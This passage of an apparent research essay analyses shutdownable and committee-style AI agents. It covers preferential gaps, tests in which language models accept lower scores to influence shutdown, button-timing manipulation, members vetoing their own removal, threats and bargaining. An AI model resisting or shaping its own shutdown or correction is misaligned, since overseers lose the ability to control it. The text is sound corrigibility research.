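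An agent with complete preferences can't have this pattern, as Thornley shows in *The shutdown problem*, an earlier version of the proposal. If such an agent is indifferent between a given shutdown at noon and a shutdown at midnight with $1 earned, it prefers a shutdown at midnight with $2 earned to the shutdown at noon, which could give it a reason to delay shutdown. An agent with preferential gaps avoids this, and Thornley proves that under some further conditions it will never pay to change when it shuts down.

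Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards shutdownable agents*, tested a way to train such gaps into four language models. They gave a model less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length, so it learned to vary its choice at random. They then tested whether the models would accept lower scores to influence shutdown. In one test, a model has to summarize a legal case, and the summary will score 3 if shutdown comes early and 9 if it comes late. The model can reduce the chance of early shutdown from 65 percent to 25 percent, but the work involved lowers both scores by 2.

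Reducing the chance of shutdown raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so a model that maximized its expected score would do it. A model with Thornley's gaps would not, because doing so would lower its score no matter when shutdown came. Compared with ordinary training, the new method lowered by 5 to 20 percentage points the share of answers in which models accepted a loss to influence shutdown, but they still did so in 66 to 93 percent of their answers.

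A gap is a lack of preference, while a veto is part of a procedure for deciding. Thornley's agent can have gaps without having any members. If it must choose between a short life and a long one, it chooses at random, whereas a committee whose members disagree keeps the default.

Thornley's agent and a committee also respond differently to a change that would improve the work and delay shutdown. Suppose extra computing power would raise the summary's score by a point no matter when shutdown came, but would also make a late shutdown more likely. Thornley's agent would accept the extra power, because its summary would score higher whether shutdown came early or late. A committee might refuse, because a member that wanted an early shutdown could lose more from the delay than it gained from the better summary.

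Thorstad objects that ignoring the length of its life can make an agent do much worse. Suppose an agent collects coins and can press a button to get more time. Cullen and colleagues train such an agent to press the button with a probability of about one half and to collect as many coins as it can in the time it has. It would still do this if the extra time let it collect a thousand times as many coins. Thorstad compares this to refusing to pay taxes because you would be better off with the money whether or not you go to jail. This reasoning leaves out how paying affects your chance of going to jail. Cullen and colleagues recognize that their measure of usefulness leaves out the benefit of a longer life.

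An agent with gaps might also influence when the button gets pressed without changing how often. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes how. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures. Someone presses the button in 50 of them, and of the rest, 25 turn out well for the agent and 25 turn out poorly. The agent causes a press in ten of the poor futures. It also prevents the press in ten futures where it would have happened, and makes those turn out well. The button still gets pressed in 50 futures, but now 35 of the others are good for the agent and only 15 are poor. The agent has gained without preferring either state of the button, while people have lost some of their control over it.

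Thornley replies that resisting shutdown uses up resources, so the agent already prefers not to resist. Plans like this one might fill gaps in its preferences, but they wouldn't reverse a preference it already had.

### Protecting goals and protecting vetoes

Training an AI to have certain preferences may not be enough if it can later change them. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) calls an AI's alignment reflectively stable if the AI would keep its goals when given the chance to modify itself. Bostrom expects most agents to protect their goals, because a future self without a goal is less likely to achieve it. According to an article from IEET, a technology ethics institute, Bostrom considers protecting goals more important for AI systems than survival. Whether an agent needs to survive depends heavily on its goal, but its reason to protect the goal does not. Gallow,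 in *Instrumental Divergence*, also found that even agents with random desires are biased towards preserving them.

Each member of a committee has a reason to protect its veto, even though the committee has no single goal to protect. Suppose the chess and checkers members of Omohundro's robot share ten hours of computing a day and win five games each. If the checkers member left, the chess member could use all ten hours and win ten games. The checkers member would go from five wins to none, so it vetoes its own removal. The chess member would veto its own removal for the same reason. The committee's membership therefore stays the same, even though each member would be better off without the other.

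Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rational agents need not preserve their goals, because an agent that has abandoned a goal no longer has it and so has no reason to regret the change. But the checkers member still has its goal when the committee votes on whether to remove that member, so it has a reason to object. Their argument fits better when a member loses interest in its own goal, because the other members may then have no reason to prevent the change.

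The unanimity rule protects a member only if the others have to follow it. Wentworth and Lorell assume that their two members will negotiate, but they list preventing a member from breaking out and acting alone as an unsolved problem. One commenter expects each member to try to get rid of the other's veto by destroying the other member.

Suppose the chess and checkers members could fight for control, which would use up two of the ten hours and leave the winner with eight. With even odds, each would expect four wins, fewer than the five it gets by sharing, so both would agree to a lock that made fighting impossible. But if the chess member had a 70 percent chance of winning the fight, it would expect 5.6 wins from fighting and would refuse the lock.

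An upgrade that makes one member much more capable can therefore put another member's veto at risk. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to, because the improved version could threaten the original much as a smarter-than-human AI could threaten people. In a committee, this threat can come from another member. The checkers member might veto a faster processor because of what the chess member could do with it, even if both got the same share of computing time.

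### When members would agree to a removal or an addition

A member has no reason to veto its own removal if it has nothing left to lose. For example, the library robot's catalogue member could agree to leave if nothing could undo its work. A member might also agree to leave if it was sure that another member would always veto the same changes, or if the others offered it enough in return.

A member's power to veto its own removal depends on the default too. Suppose the robot's owner will scrap it tomorrow unless it gives up checkers. If the committee does nothing, neither member will win any more games. If it removes the checkers member, chess gets ten wins a day and checkers still gets none. The checkers member is no worse off than under the default, so it can't veto its removal, though it would have done so before the threat. An outsider who can threaten the whole agent can therefore change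 its membership without overriding anyone's veto.

A committee can add a member only if every existing member agrees. The newcomer has no veto until it joins, so the others can turn it away however much it would gain. They might admit it if it brought something they wanted. According to the IEET article, Bostrom thinks an agent might change its goals to win the trust of partners it needs. A committee could do this by adding a member that pursues a partner's goal.

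Suppose a Go club offers the robot four more hours of computing a day if it admits a Go member with a right to two of them. The chess and checkers members would each get one more hour, and so one more win. But the Go member could veto later offers, and they couldn't remove it without its consent. It would veto, for example, an offer that gave chess and checkers three more wins each but cost it one, with no way to compensate it. The chess and checkers members do better to admit the Go member only if the chance of such an offer is below one in three, because then one sure win is worth more to them than the chance of three.

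A new member could also correct the other members' mistakes. One commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's proposal suggested adding a third member that had accurate beliefs about the button and cared only about making money from bets inside the AI. It would know that the ticket in the earlier example was worthless, and could profit by betting against the members that wanted to buy it. The commenter didn't know whether this addition would give the AI a reason to influence the button again. It might, because a member that can bet on the button and knows that the AI's actions affect the button could profit by changing the outcome.

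## Gains that first require a loss

Most resources take investment to acquire. A mining company spends money for years before it sells any ore, and a student gives up wages now to earn more later. A committee that needs every member's consent can have trouble making such investments, because the loss comes first and one member may bear all of it.

The research station's third proposal, to add six racks of computers and clear two hectares of forest, passed when the members judged it as a whole. If the racks have to stand on the cleared land, the proposal has two steps.

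| Step | A (simulations) | B (forest) | C (storm warnings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear two hectares (0, −2, 0) | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Add six racks (6, 0, 0) | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| Both | 18 | 2 | 6 |

A committee that judges each step alone won't take the first step, clearing the land, because B would lose 4. It wouldn't take that step even if B left, since A and C gain nothing from bare ground and the unanimity rule requires at least one member to gain. An agent with only A's goals that looked just one step ahead would have no reason to clear the land either.

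A committee that judges whole plans compares the end of each plan with the default. Clearing and then building leaves B 2 points ahead of the default and the others further ahead, so the committee accepts the plan.

The order of the steps matters too. If the station could put the racks in an existing building and clear the forest later, a committee that judged each step alone would approve the racks and then refuse the clearing. B would gain 6 instead of 2, and the village would keep its forest.

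The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the general problem that a series of choices can serve someone badly even though each choice seems fine by itself. B's veto of the clearing looks sensible on its own, but it deprives every member, including B, of the gain from the whole plan.

### What step-by-step vetoes protect against

Judging each step alone does ensure that, as with the pizza swaps, no series of approved steps can leave the committee with something it likes less than what it started with. A committee that accepts temporary losses gives up this protection and needs another way to avoid ending up worse off.

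A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent poorer even though the agent prefers to make each one. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives the example of a job candidate who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because the added prestige outweighs a small difference in pay. But the candidate prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because the difference in pay is large. A corrupt dean charges $20 for each swap to a contract the candidate prefers. After three swaps, the candidate has the original contract again and is $60 poorer.

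The candidate has followed a dominated strategy, which means another available strategy was better in some respect the candidate cared about and worse in none. Refusing every swap would have left the candidate with the same job and $60 more. Someone who foresaw all three offers could avoid this trap, but Gustafsson constructs others that work on people with circular preferences even if they plan ahead.

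The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for preferential gaps in 1997. It works like the earlier pair of trades, from generous pepperoni pizza to mushroom and then to ordinary pepperoni, except that the agent knows in advance that both offers are coming. (Philosophers usually call these pizzas A, B and A−, but two of those letters already belong to members of the station's committee.)

The job candidate's preferences favor every swap, which makes the dean's money pump "forcing" in Gustafsson's terms. The money pump used against the pizza agent is "non-forcing", because the agent could refuse either swap without going against its preferences. A non-forcing pump is an unreliable way to exploit anyone. If the agent stops at mushroom, the other party has only exchanged one pizza for another.

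### Refusing anything worse than what the agent turned down

Thornley argues that an agent with preferential gaps can avoid such losses by following a policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the generous pepperoni for mushroom, it refuses the ordinary pepperoni. It still has no preference between ordinary pepperoni and mushroom, but it uses its memory of what it turned down to settle the choice.

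The policy would be less attractive if it sometimes made an agent choose against its own preferences. Thornley proves that this never happens, assuming that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which trades it will be offered, and that it can reason backward, predicting its later choices and taking them into account now. An agent without that knowledge or reasoning ability might still end up worse off, but we could blame its ignorance or poor reasoning instead of its preferences.

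Suppose the agent can either stop with option X or go on to a choice between Y and Z. It goes on only if at least one of Y and Z is no worse than X. If it goes on and Y is worse than X, the policy requires it to choose Z. This would go against its preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But then Z, being worse than Y, would also be worse than X, and the agent would not have gone on. The same reasoning works with more than three options.

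At the research station, X is the untouched forest, Y is bare ground and Z is the cleared land with six racks on it. If the committee clears the forest, the policy forbids it to stop there, because bare ground is worse for B than the forest and better for nobody. It has to go on to build the racks, which every member wants by then. The policy therefore lets the committee accept a temporary loss without the loss becoming permanent.

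### Gustafsson's case for complete preferences

Under Thornley's policy, whether an agent may choose ordinary pepperoni depends on which pizza it used to have. Gustafsson rejects this kind of reasoning and holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still get. On this view, once the generous pepperoni is gone, its loss is irrelevant, so it can't be irrational to choose ordinary pepperoni over mushroom.

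Yet Gustafsson also holds that making both swaps is irrational, because the agent knowingly pays for something it could have kept for free. If the second swap is not irrational, the first must be the mistake. Whether the first swap is rational can't depend on what the agent actually does afterwards, so it is a mistake even if the agent would have stopped at mushroom.

This leads Gustafsson to a principle of precaution. An agent should not pass up an option if doing so could leave it with something worse and could not leave it with anything better. An agent that follows this principle avoids Chang's money pump by refusing the first swap. But Gustafsson uses the same principle to construct a forcing money pump.

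Suppose an agent has a whole pepperoni pizza and knows it will get up to four offers. If it accepts one, the offers stop. If it refuses all four, it keeps its pizza.

| Offer | What the agent has if it accepts |
|---|---|
| First | Pepperoni with one slice missing |
| Second | Pepperoni with two slices missing |
| Third | A whole mushroom pizza |
| Fourth | Mushroom with one slice missing |

The agent prefers more slices of the same kind of pizza, but has a preferential gap between any of the pepperoni pizzas and any of the mushroom ones. We can work out its choices by reasoning backward from the last offer.

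- **Fourth offer.** The agent has no preference between keeping its pepperoni and taking the incomplete mushroom pizza, so it might do either.
- **Third offer.** Refusing could leave it with the incomplete mushroom pizza, which is worse than the whole one on offer, and could not leave it with anything it prefers to the whole one. Precaution therefore requires it to accept.
- **Second offer.** Since it would accept the third offer, it is really choosing between pepperoni with two slices missing and a whole mushroom pizza. It has no preference, so it might do either.
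- **First offer.** Refusing could leave it with two slices missing instead of one, and could not leave it with anything it prefers to one slice missing. Precaution requires it to accept.

The agent gives up a slice to keep a pizza it could have kept whole by refusing every offer. Gustafsson concludes that rational preferences are complete, meaning that they have no gaps. The book's arguments for transitivity and for the standard independence axiom rely on this conclusion, but its argument against circular preferences does not.

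The pizza committee from earlier would keep its whole pizza, because the pepperoni member would veto all four offers. If the members know this, refusing the first offer carries no risk, so they don't need to take precautions. Gustafsson considers a similar case in which an agent is certain how it will choose when its preferences don't settle the matter. He replies that the argument for precaution doesn't depend on what the agent expects. But an agent that knows a bad outcome won't happen has little reason to give something up to avoid it.

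Gustafsson also discusses a rule close to Thornley's, which is to stick to a plan unless you prefer to abandon it. Gustafsson accepts that the argument for completeness would fail if rationality required this. But suppose the agent planned to keep its pepperoni and has reached the fourth offer. Its only reason not to plan on the incomplete mushroom pizza was that it could have had a whole one. The whole pizza is no longer available, so Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in abandoning the plan.

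Even if this is right, sticking to the plan isn't irrational either. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's conclusion is about what rationality requires, while arguments about advanced AI depend on what such systems will do. An AI that reliably follows Thornley's policy would not lose a slice, whether or not rationality requires that policy.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a series of choices can be irrational when no single choice in it is. Gustafsson discusses an example from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz that treats an undecided agent much like a committee. One ranking puts mushroom first, generous pepperoni second and ordinary pepperoni last. The other puts generous pepperoni first, ordinary pepperoni second and mushroom last. The first ranking supports swapping generous pepperoni for mushroom, and the second supports swapping mushroom for ordinary pepperoni, but both rank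 the result below the starting point. Gustafsson replies that if no single choice is irrational, nothing guides the agent away from the bad series at any moment. A committee whose members took turns deciding could make both swaps. Under the unanimity rule, the second member would veto the first one.

Other philosophers defend incomplete preferences. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) argue that such preferences are so common in ordinary life that decision theory should accommodate them. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley uses a choice between a scuba diving holiday and a safari to argue that someone can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time.

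### A rule for choosing whole plans

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proves that an agent can keep its preferential gaps and avoid dominated strategies, even under uncertainty. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. A committee that judges each step alone is unexploitable but not opportunistic. Nobody can pump it for money, but judging this way makes the station's committee miss an investment that would benefit all three members.

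Petersen's rule, called Dynamic Strong Maximality, has two parts. The agent first discards every plan that it likes less than another available plan, along with any plan it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. This part comes from Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), which also argues that rationality doesn't require complete preferences. If several plans remain, the agent drops any plan that was a worse choice than another remaining plan from an earlier point of view.

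Suppose the agent has swapped its generous pepperoni for mushroom and can now get ordinary pepperoni instead. The first part of the rule allows both options. But at the start, when generous pepperoni was available, mushroom was an acceptable choice and ordinary pepperoni was not, so under the second part the agent keeps the mushroom. The second part applies only to choices that the agent's preferences leave open, so it never requires the agent to choose against those preferences.

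Petersen's main result is that an agent following this rule never carries out a plan when it prefers another available plan. With uncertainty, the most general version of the result requires the agent to work backward from its last possible choices and to have stable preferences. The second part of the rule is essential here. Petersen shows that an agent working backward with only Bradley's part can still miss a better plan.

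If the only possible plans at the station are to leave the forest alone, to clear it and stop, or to clear it and build, an agent with the committee's preferences has to clear it and build, because the other two plans are worse for every member. Incomplete preferences therefore don't prevent an agent from making long-term investments in resources, as long as it can plan.

### Whether the gaps close over time

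If an agent must keep remembering what it turned down, it may eventually act as if it had complete preferences, a process Petersen calls trammelling. Arguments about single-goal agents would then apply to it after all.

Petersen and Eric Chen argue that it doesn't happen when the agent can foresee its possible choices, or at least assign them probabilities. They describe a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule sets off, we can predict which it will reach, but it was free to choose either. They acknowledge that their argument is conceptual and not a proof.

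Gaps can close when an offer comes as a complete surprise. Suppose the agent chooses mushroom over generous pepperoni, expecting no further offers, and someone then offers it ordinary pepperoni. To avoid ending up with something worse than what it turned down, it has to refuse, as it would if it preferred mushroom to ordinary pepperoni.

Petersen proves a limit on how far this can go in choices without chance events. No gaps close unless new options appear. When they do appear, the limit applies if the options fall into separate classes, where the agent ranks every pair within a class and no pair across classes. The agent can then always choose among the best options from the different classes.

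Many committees don't meet this condition. The pizza committee ranks plain below both pepperoni and mushroom, so all three would have to be in one class, but it doesn't rank pepperoni against mushroom. The condition also fails when every member places a fixed positive value on computing power. For any two options the committee can't rank, a third option with enough extra computing power would be preferred to both. Petersen's limit therefore doesn't cover the committees that are most likely to agree to gain resources.

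In a comment on Petersen's post, Wentworth objects that the rule closes the gaps in the agent's preferences at the start. The agent picks one of the acceptable plans and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences that favor that plan. It might even stop people from changing the plan. Petersen replies that the agent could also have chosen the other plans, so it might choose differently if it faced the same choice again.

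An agent's preferences may not be enough to predict which of several acceptable plans it will adopt. But once the station has started clearing the forest, the fact that it could have chosen another plan may not help the villagers.

### Why one member may still refuse

Avoiding dominated strategies protects the committee as a whole but not every member. A plan can leave B much worse off without being dominated, as long as another member does better under it than under any alternative.

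So far, the committee has had only one use for the cleared land. Everyone wants the racks once the trees are gone, so B can count on them. Suppose instead that the committee could use all six racks for A's simulations, which would make each rack worth 4 to A and nothing to the other members.

| Plan | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the forest alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear it and stop | 0 | −4 | 0 |
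| Clear it and share the racks | 18 | 2 | 6 |
| Clear it and use the racks only for simulations | 24 | −4 | 0 |

The committee has no preference between leaving the forest alone and the simulations-only plan, because A does better under one and B under the other. Thornley's policy therefore doesn't rule out the simulations-only plan, even though the committee turned down leaving the forest alone. Petersen's rule allows it too, because no other plan is as good for A.

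The unanimity rule blocks the simulations-only plan if the members judge whole plans against the untouched forest, since B would end up 4 points below the default. But B loses this protection if bare ground becomes the default after the clearing. Both ways of using the racks would then be Pareto improvements. B would already be at −4, so it would have no grounds to veto the simulations-only plan. If A proposed that plan first, the committee would approve it. A could then veto a switch to sharing, which would lower A's score from 24 to 18.

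If B foresees this, it will agree to the clearing only if it is confident enough that the members will share the racks. Let p be the probability that they share them, and suppose they otherwise use them only for simulations. B gains from the whole plan on average if

2p − 4(1 − p) > 0,

which means that p must be greater than two thirds. An agent that added up the three members' scores would clear the forest whatever the value of p, because even the simulations-only plan has a total score of 20.

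The committee could reduce B's risk by doing the work in two stages, each clearing one hectare and adding three racks. B would be 2 points down after the first clearing instead of 4. If the members then shared the racks, B would be 1 point ahead before deciding about the second hectare. B could refuse to clear the second hectare if they had not shared. But each stage would begin with a loss for B, so B would still need a reason to believe that A would agree to share.

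## Bargains among members and what they do to convergence

B could trust A to share the racks if A were able to make an unbreakable promise. A contract is a binding agreement in which members give up some vetoes in return for something else. With contracts, members can approve changes together that they would block separately, and the committee starts to resemble the single-goal agents in the usual arguments about resources.

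### Two vetoed proposals that pass together

Suppose the research station is considering two proposals. The first, which B vetoed earlier, would add two racks of computers and clear two hectares of forest. The second would give up half a rack to pay for replanting two hectares. A and C veto it because they would lose computing power and don't care about the forest.

| Proposal | A | B | C | Result |
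|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear for racks (2, −2, 0) | 6 | −2 | 2 | B vetoes |
| Replant (−0.5, 2, 0) | −1.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 | A and C veto |
| Both (1.5, 0, 0) | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | passes |

If the members vote on the two as a package, all of them gain. The station ends up with one and a half extra racks and as much forest as before. The villagers may be less satisfied, because B's score counts a replanted hectare as full replacement for a cleared one, and saplings provide no timber for years.

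Packages make gains in resources easier to approve than most other changes, because the members can use the gain itself to make up for their losses. Here half a rack of the new computing power pays for the trees. A could instead have offered B more computing time for tracking wildlife. A change that brings in nothing useful leaves the members with less to share out.

Members can agree to a package even if only some of its parts will happen. Suppose only one of the two proposals will come up, each with equal probability, and the members agree in advance to accept whichever it is. On average A gains 2.25, and B and C gain 0.75 each, so all three would sign. But if the chance to clear the forest comes up, B loses 2 and would want to veto it. The agreement therefore works only if it still binds members after they learn that they have lost.

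### Complete contracts and weighted sums

A complete contract would specify a policy, which is what the agent does in every situation it could face. Each policy gives each member some expected utility. A policy is efficient if no other policy would be a Pareto improvement on it.

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) proves that every efficient policy maximizes some weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, with no negative weights. The proof assumes the agent can choose between policies by lottery. If the members also have the same beliefs, the weighted sum is the expected value of a single utility function, w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …, and the agent acts as if it had one goal.

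We can see why by plotting the robot's four schedules from earlier, with the chess member's score on the horizontal axis and the checkers member's score on the vertical axis. Idle is at (0, 0), checkers only at (0, 1), mixed at (0.75, 0.75) and chess only at (1, 0). A lottery between two schedules falls on the straight line between their points, so the possible points form a convex set, a shape with no dents or holes.

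The mixed schedule is efficient, so no possible point lies above and to the right of it. The possible points and the points better for both members form two convex regions that don't overlap, so a straight line through (0.75, 0.75) separates them. The line has the form w₁x + w₂y = constant. Every possible point is on or below it, so no schedule has a higher weighted sum than the mixed one. Neither weight can be negative, or some of the points better for both members would fall on the wrong side. With three members the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a hyperplane, so mathematicians call this a supporting-hyperplane argument.

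Without lotteries, a schedule can be efficient even though no weights select it. If the mixed schedule gave each member only 0.4, it would be efficient, but one of the two single-game schedules would have a weighted average of at least 0.5 whatever the weights. With lotteries, a coin toss between chess and checkers would give each member an expected 0.5, so the mixed schedule would no longer be efficient.

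*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) points out that the converse also holds if every weight is positive. A policy that maximizes the weighted sum must then be efficient, because a change that helped one member and hurt nobody would raise the sum.

For small changes, the committee's separate tests become one:

(Σ w_i g_i) · d ≥ 0.

The weighted test accepts every change the members would accept unanimously, because if every member's score is at least zero, so is any weighted sum of the scores. It also accepts many changes that at least one member would veto. With equal weights, it accepts each half of the station's package separately, since their total scores are 6 and 1.5. The weighted test accepts half of all directions of change, while the three vetoes let through about 24 percent. Whenever it rejects a change, it accepts the opposite one.

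### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi arrived at weighted sums by another route. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, was concerned with how to judge what is good for a society. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the theorem with three assumptions. Each individual's preferences over lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The society's preferences satisfy them too. And the society respects unanimity, so it is indifferent when everyone is, and prefers one option to another when somebody does and nobody prefers the reverse. Then the society's utility function W must have the form

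W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + b,

where the U's are the individuals' utilities, the a's are positive weights and b is a constant.

If two lotteries give every individual the same expected utility, society is indifferent between them, so its utility W depends only on the individuals' utilities. Mixing two lotteries in some proportion mixes the individuals' utilities and W in the same proportion, and only a weighted sum plus a constant behaves this way. Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but later authors gave correct ones. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a group that only nearly respects unanimity still has a utility function close to a weighted sum.

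Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the group can already rank every pair of options, so it doesn't prove that a committee must have a utility function. A committee under the unanimity rule respects unanimity but can't rank every pair. Diffractor's *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* presents the result about efficient points as closely related to Harsanyi's theorem but separate from it. The weights in Harsanyi's theorem come from the group's ranking of all options, whereas in the supporting-hyperplane argument we work them out from one policy after the members have chosen it.

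Versions of Harsanyi's theorem exist for groups with incomplete preferences. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019) proved a very general version in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*. Mongin and Pivato mention work by Danan, Gajdos and Tallon that represents such a group by a set of utility functions built from sums of the individuals' utilities. In the simplest case, a committee has a range of possible weights on its members' utilities and prefers one option to another only if every set of weights in the range favors it.

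A partial contract could settle only a range of weights. Suppose the station's members agree that B's weight will be between a third and a half, with A and C splitting the rest equally. If B's weight is a third, a hectare is worth 0.4 of a rack, and if it is a half, a hectare is worth 0.67. The committee would then clear a hectare for anything above 0.67 of a rack and refuse anything below 0.4. Between those values, it would still have a gap. The unanimity rule is the extreme case, in which the range includes every set of weights.

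Harsanyi thought the theorem supported utilitarianism. Amartya Sen objected that these utilities represent choices among lotteries and might not measure well-being or strength of preference. Mongin and Pivato think the question is still open, since further assumptions could give the utilities that meaning. The dispute matters less for predicting what a committee will do, but the weights still depend on how utilities are scaled. If we double the numbers used for B's utilities, we must halve B's weight to keep the same policy, so "equal weights" has no definite meaning until the members have settled on their scales.

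### How much of the usual argument comes back

If its members share beliefs and have a complete contract, the committee acts like Omohundro's robot, which has fixed weights for chess and checkers. It sells the chess library, a sale the chess member would have vetoed. If the weights are equal, it also installs the free processor that the checkers member vetoed, because the combined score rises from 1.5 to 1.7.

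The difference is larger for survival. Under the unanimity rule, the earlier committee of ten, whose members each had a 90 percent chance of wanting to continue, resisted being switched off only about 35 percent of the time. If the members instead have equal weights and equally strong preferences, the agent resists whenever more of them want to continue than to stop, which happens 99.8 percent of the time. The default outcome then matters only when there is a tie.

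A single member's aversion to power also matters less. If B disliked racks enough to veto free ones, as in the earlier example, A and C would outweigh B with equal weights, and the agent would take the racks.

But the contract limits what the agent will give up for resources by setting an exchange rate between racks and hectares. The next table gives the number of racks the station needs before it will clear a hectare, if A and C split the remaining weight equally.

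| B's weight | Racks needed per hectare |
|---|---|
| 0 | any gain at all |
| 22 percent | 0.25 |
| 33 percent | 0.4 |
| 50 percent | 0.67 |
| 80 percent | 1.33 |
| 100 percent | 2 |

B's veto also required two racks per hectare, so no contract based on weights protects the forest better than the veto did, and only one that gave B all the weight would protect it equally well. Replanting also stops at the second row. It takes a quarter of a rack per hectare, so if B's weight is below 22 percent, the agent clears the forest and doesn't replant it.

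B would agree only to some weights, because each member compares a contract with the default before signing. Clearing without replanting leaves B at −2, and doing both leaves it at 1.5. B could accept a contract that sometimes skipped the replanting only if the chance of skipping was at most three in seven.

The weights alone don't ensure this. Critch notes that a policy that serves one party and ignores the other is efficient. Even well-chosen weights can fail to decide between two policies. When B's weight is exactly two ninths (the 22 percent in the table), clearing alone and clearing with replanting have the same weighted sum, yet one leaves B below the default and the other leaves B above it. Critch lists this among the problems a theory of negotiation still has to solve. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* suggests a model of bargaining in which each subagent has a baseline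 (what it gets if nobody trades) and subagents can pay one another.

Members can also write protections into the contract, such as a rule that the station must replant whatever it clears. That would protect the forest even if B's weight turned out to be small. The villagers, who aren't members, get such a rule only if B asks for it and doesn't later trade it away.

### When members don't know each other's values

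To agree on what B should receive for its consent, the members need to know roughly how much B would lose from the clearing and how much A would gain. B has reason to exaggerate its loss, and A to understate its gain.

The economists Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied this problem for one seller and one buyer. Each knows what an object is worth to them, but knows only the range and the probabilities of the other's value. If the two ranges overlap and any value within them is possible, no bargaining procedure can do all of the following without an outside subsidy:

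- leave each party free to walk away
- complete every trade in which the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

This applies to every kind of haggling, because any outcome the parties reach by acting strategically could also come from a procedure in which each party does best by being honest. Such a procedure must reward each party enough for telling the truth that lying gains them nothing, and these rewards can add up to more than the trade produces.

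Suppose A gives B computing time in exchange for B's consent to the clearing. B's loss from the clearing and A's gain from it are each equivalent to between 0 and 1 hour, with all values equally likely. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the best possible procedure completes a deal only when A's gain exceeds B's loss by at least a quarter of an hour. In one such procedure, which Chatterjee and Samuelson had analysed, A and B each name an amount of computing time simultaneously and split the difference if A's offer is higher than B's demand. If B's loss is 0.4 hours and A's gain is 0.6, B demands 0.52 and A offers 0.48. They fail to agree, although a deal at 0.5 would have benefited both.

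In this example, 44 percent of the worthwhile deals fail, but they are the least valuable ones, so the members still get 84 percent of the possible gain. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee 2007) proves that at most half of the possible gain is lost if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. Private information may therefore stop many of a committee's small bargains but not the large ones, and large gains in resources matter most in arguments about convergence.

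Efficient trade is impossible only under certain assumptions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then allows every worthwhile trade. Garratt and Pycia (2014) find in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient trade can also be possible when the value people put on the object depends on how much money they have. And the members of one agent might be able to inspect each other's goals directly, which would remove the problem.

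Being able to inspect each other doesn't guarantee a deal, though. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) considers players that act through programs able to read one another's source code. They can still fail to coordinate because they prefer different efficient outcomes and may insist on incompatible ones. The programs can partly remedy this by renegotiating when it happens.

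### Costs, broken promises and threats

Bargaining takes time and computing power. If ten separate events could each happen or not, a complete contract has to cover 1,024 situations. If B would lose the equivalent of more than 1.5 points by working it out, B would rather not discuss the station's package at all. Agreeing on weights covers every situation with less work, since the agent can work out the details as they arise. But the agent then needs to know each member's utilities, and members may misreport them. If B claimed that a hectare was worth 4 instead of 2, an agent with equal weights would demand 0.8 of a rack per hectare instead of 0.4.

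Even a simple package fails if nobody can enforce it. If the station clears the forest first, A and C have their racks and no longer want to pay for replanting. If it replants first, B has its trees and vetoes the clearing. As with sharing the racks, B would have to trust the others before agreeing to clear first. Here it would need to think they were more than 57 percent likely to keep their promise.

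Repeated dealings can replace enforcement. Suppose B would never deal again with members that broke a promise. A would save 1.5 now by refusing to replant but lose 4.5 from each later package. C would save 0.5 and lose 1.5. Both do better by keeping the promise if each package has at least a one in four chance of being followed by another. This works less well for a single very large gain, after which A and C might not need B's cooperation again.

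Threats can lead members to approve a harmful gain even under the unanimity rule. Suppose A controls the station's fire alarms and threatens to let two hectares burn unless the others approve clearing without replanting. If the fire is the default, B prefers the clearing, which leaves it at −2 instead of −4, and nobody vetoes it. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* describes several standard bargaining solutions in which threats affect what everyone receives, because payoffs are calculated from contests between two opposing coalitions, each trying to maximize its own utility minus the other's. A member that expects to bargain this way has a reason to acquire the means to hurt the others, and they have a reason to veto anything that would provide those means.

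### Members that disagree about the facts

So far the members have had the same beliefs. When their beliefs differ, they can also gain, by their own estimates, from betting against each other. Critch gives the example of Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Although they know each other's beliefs, Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will look green.

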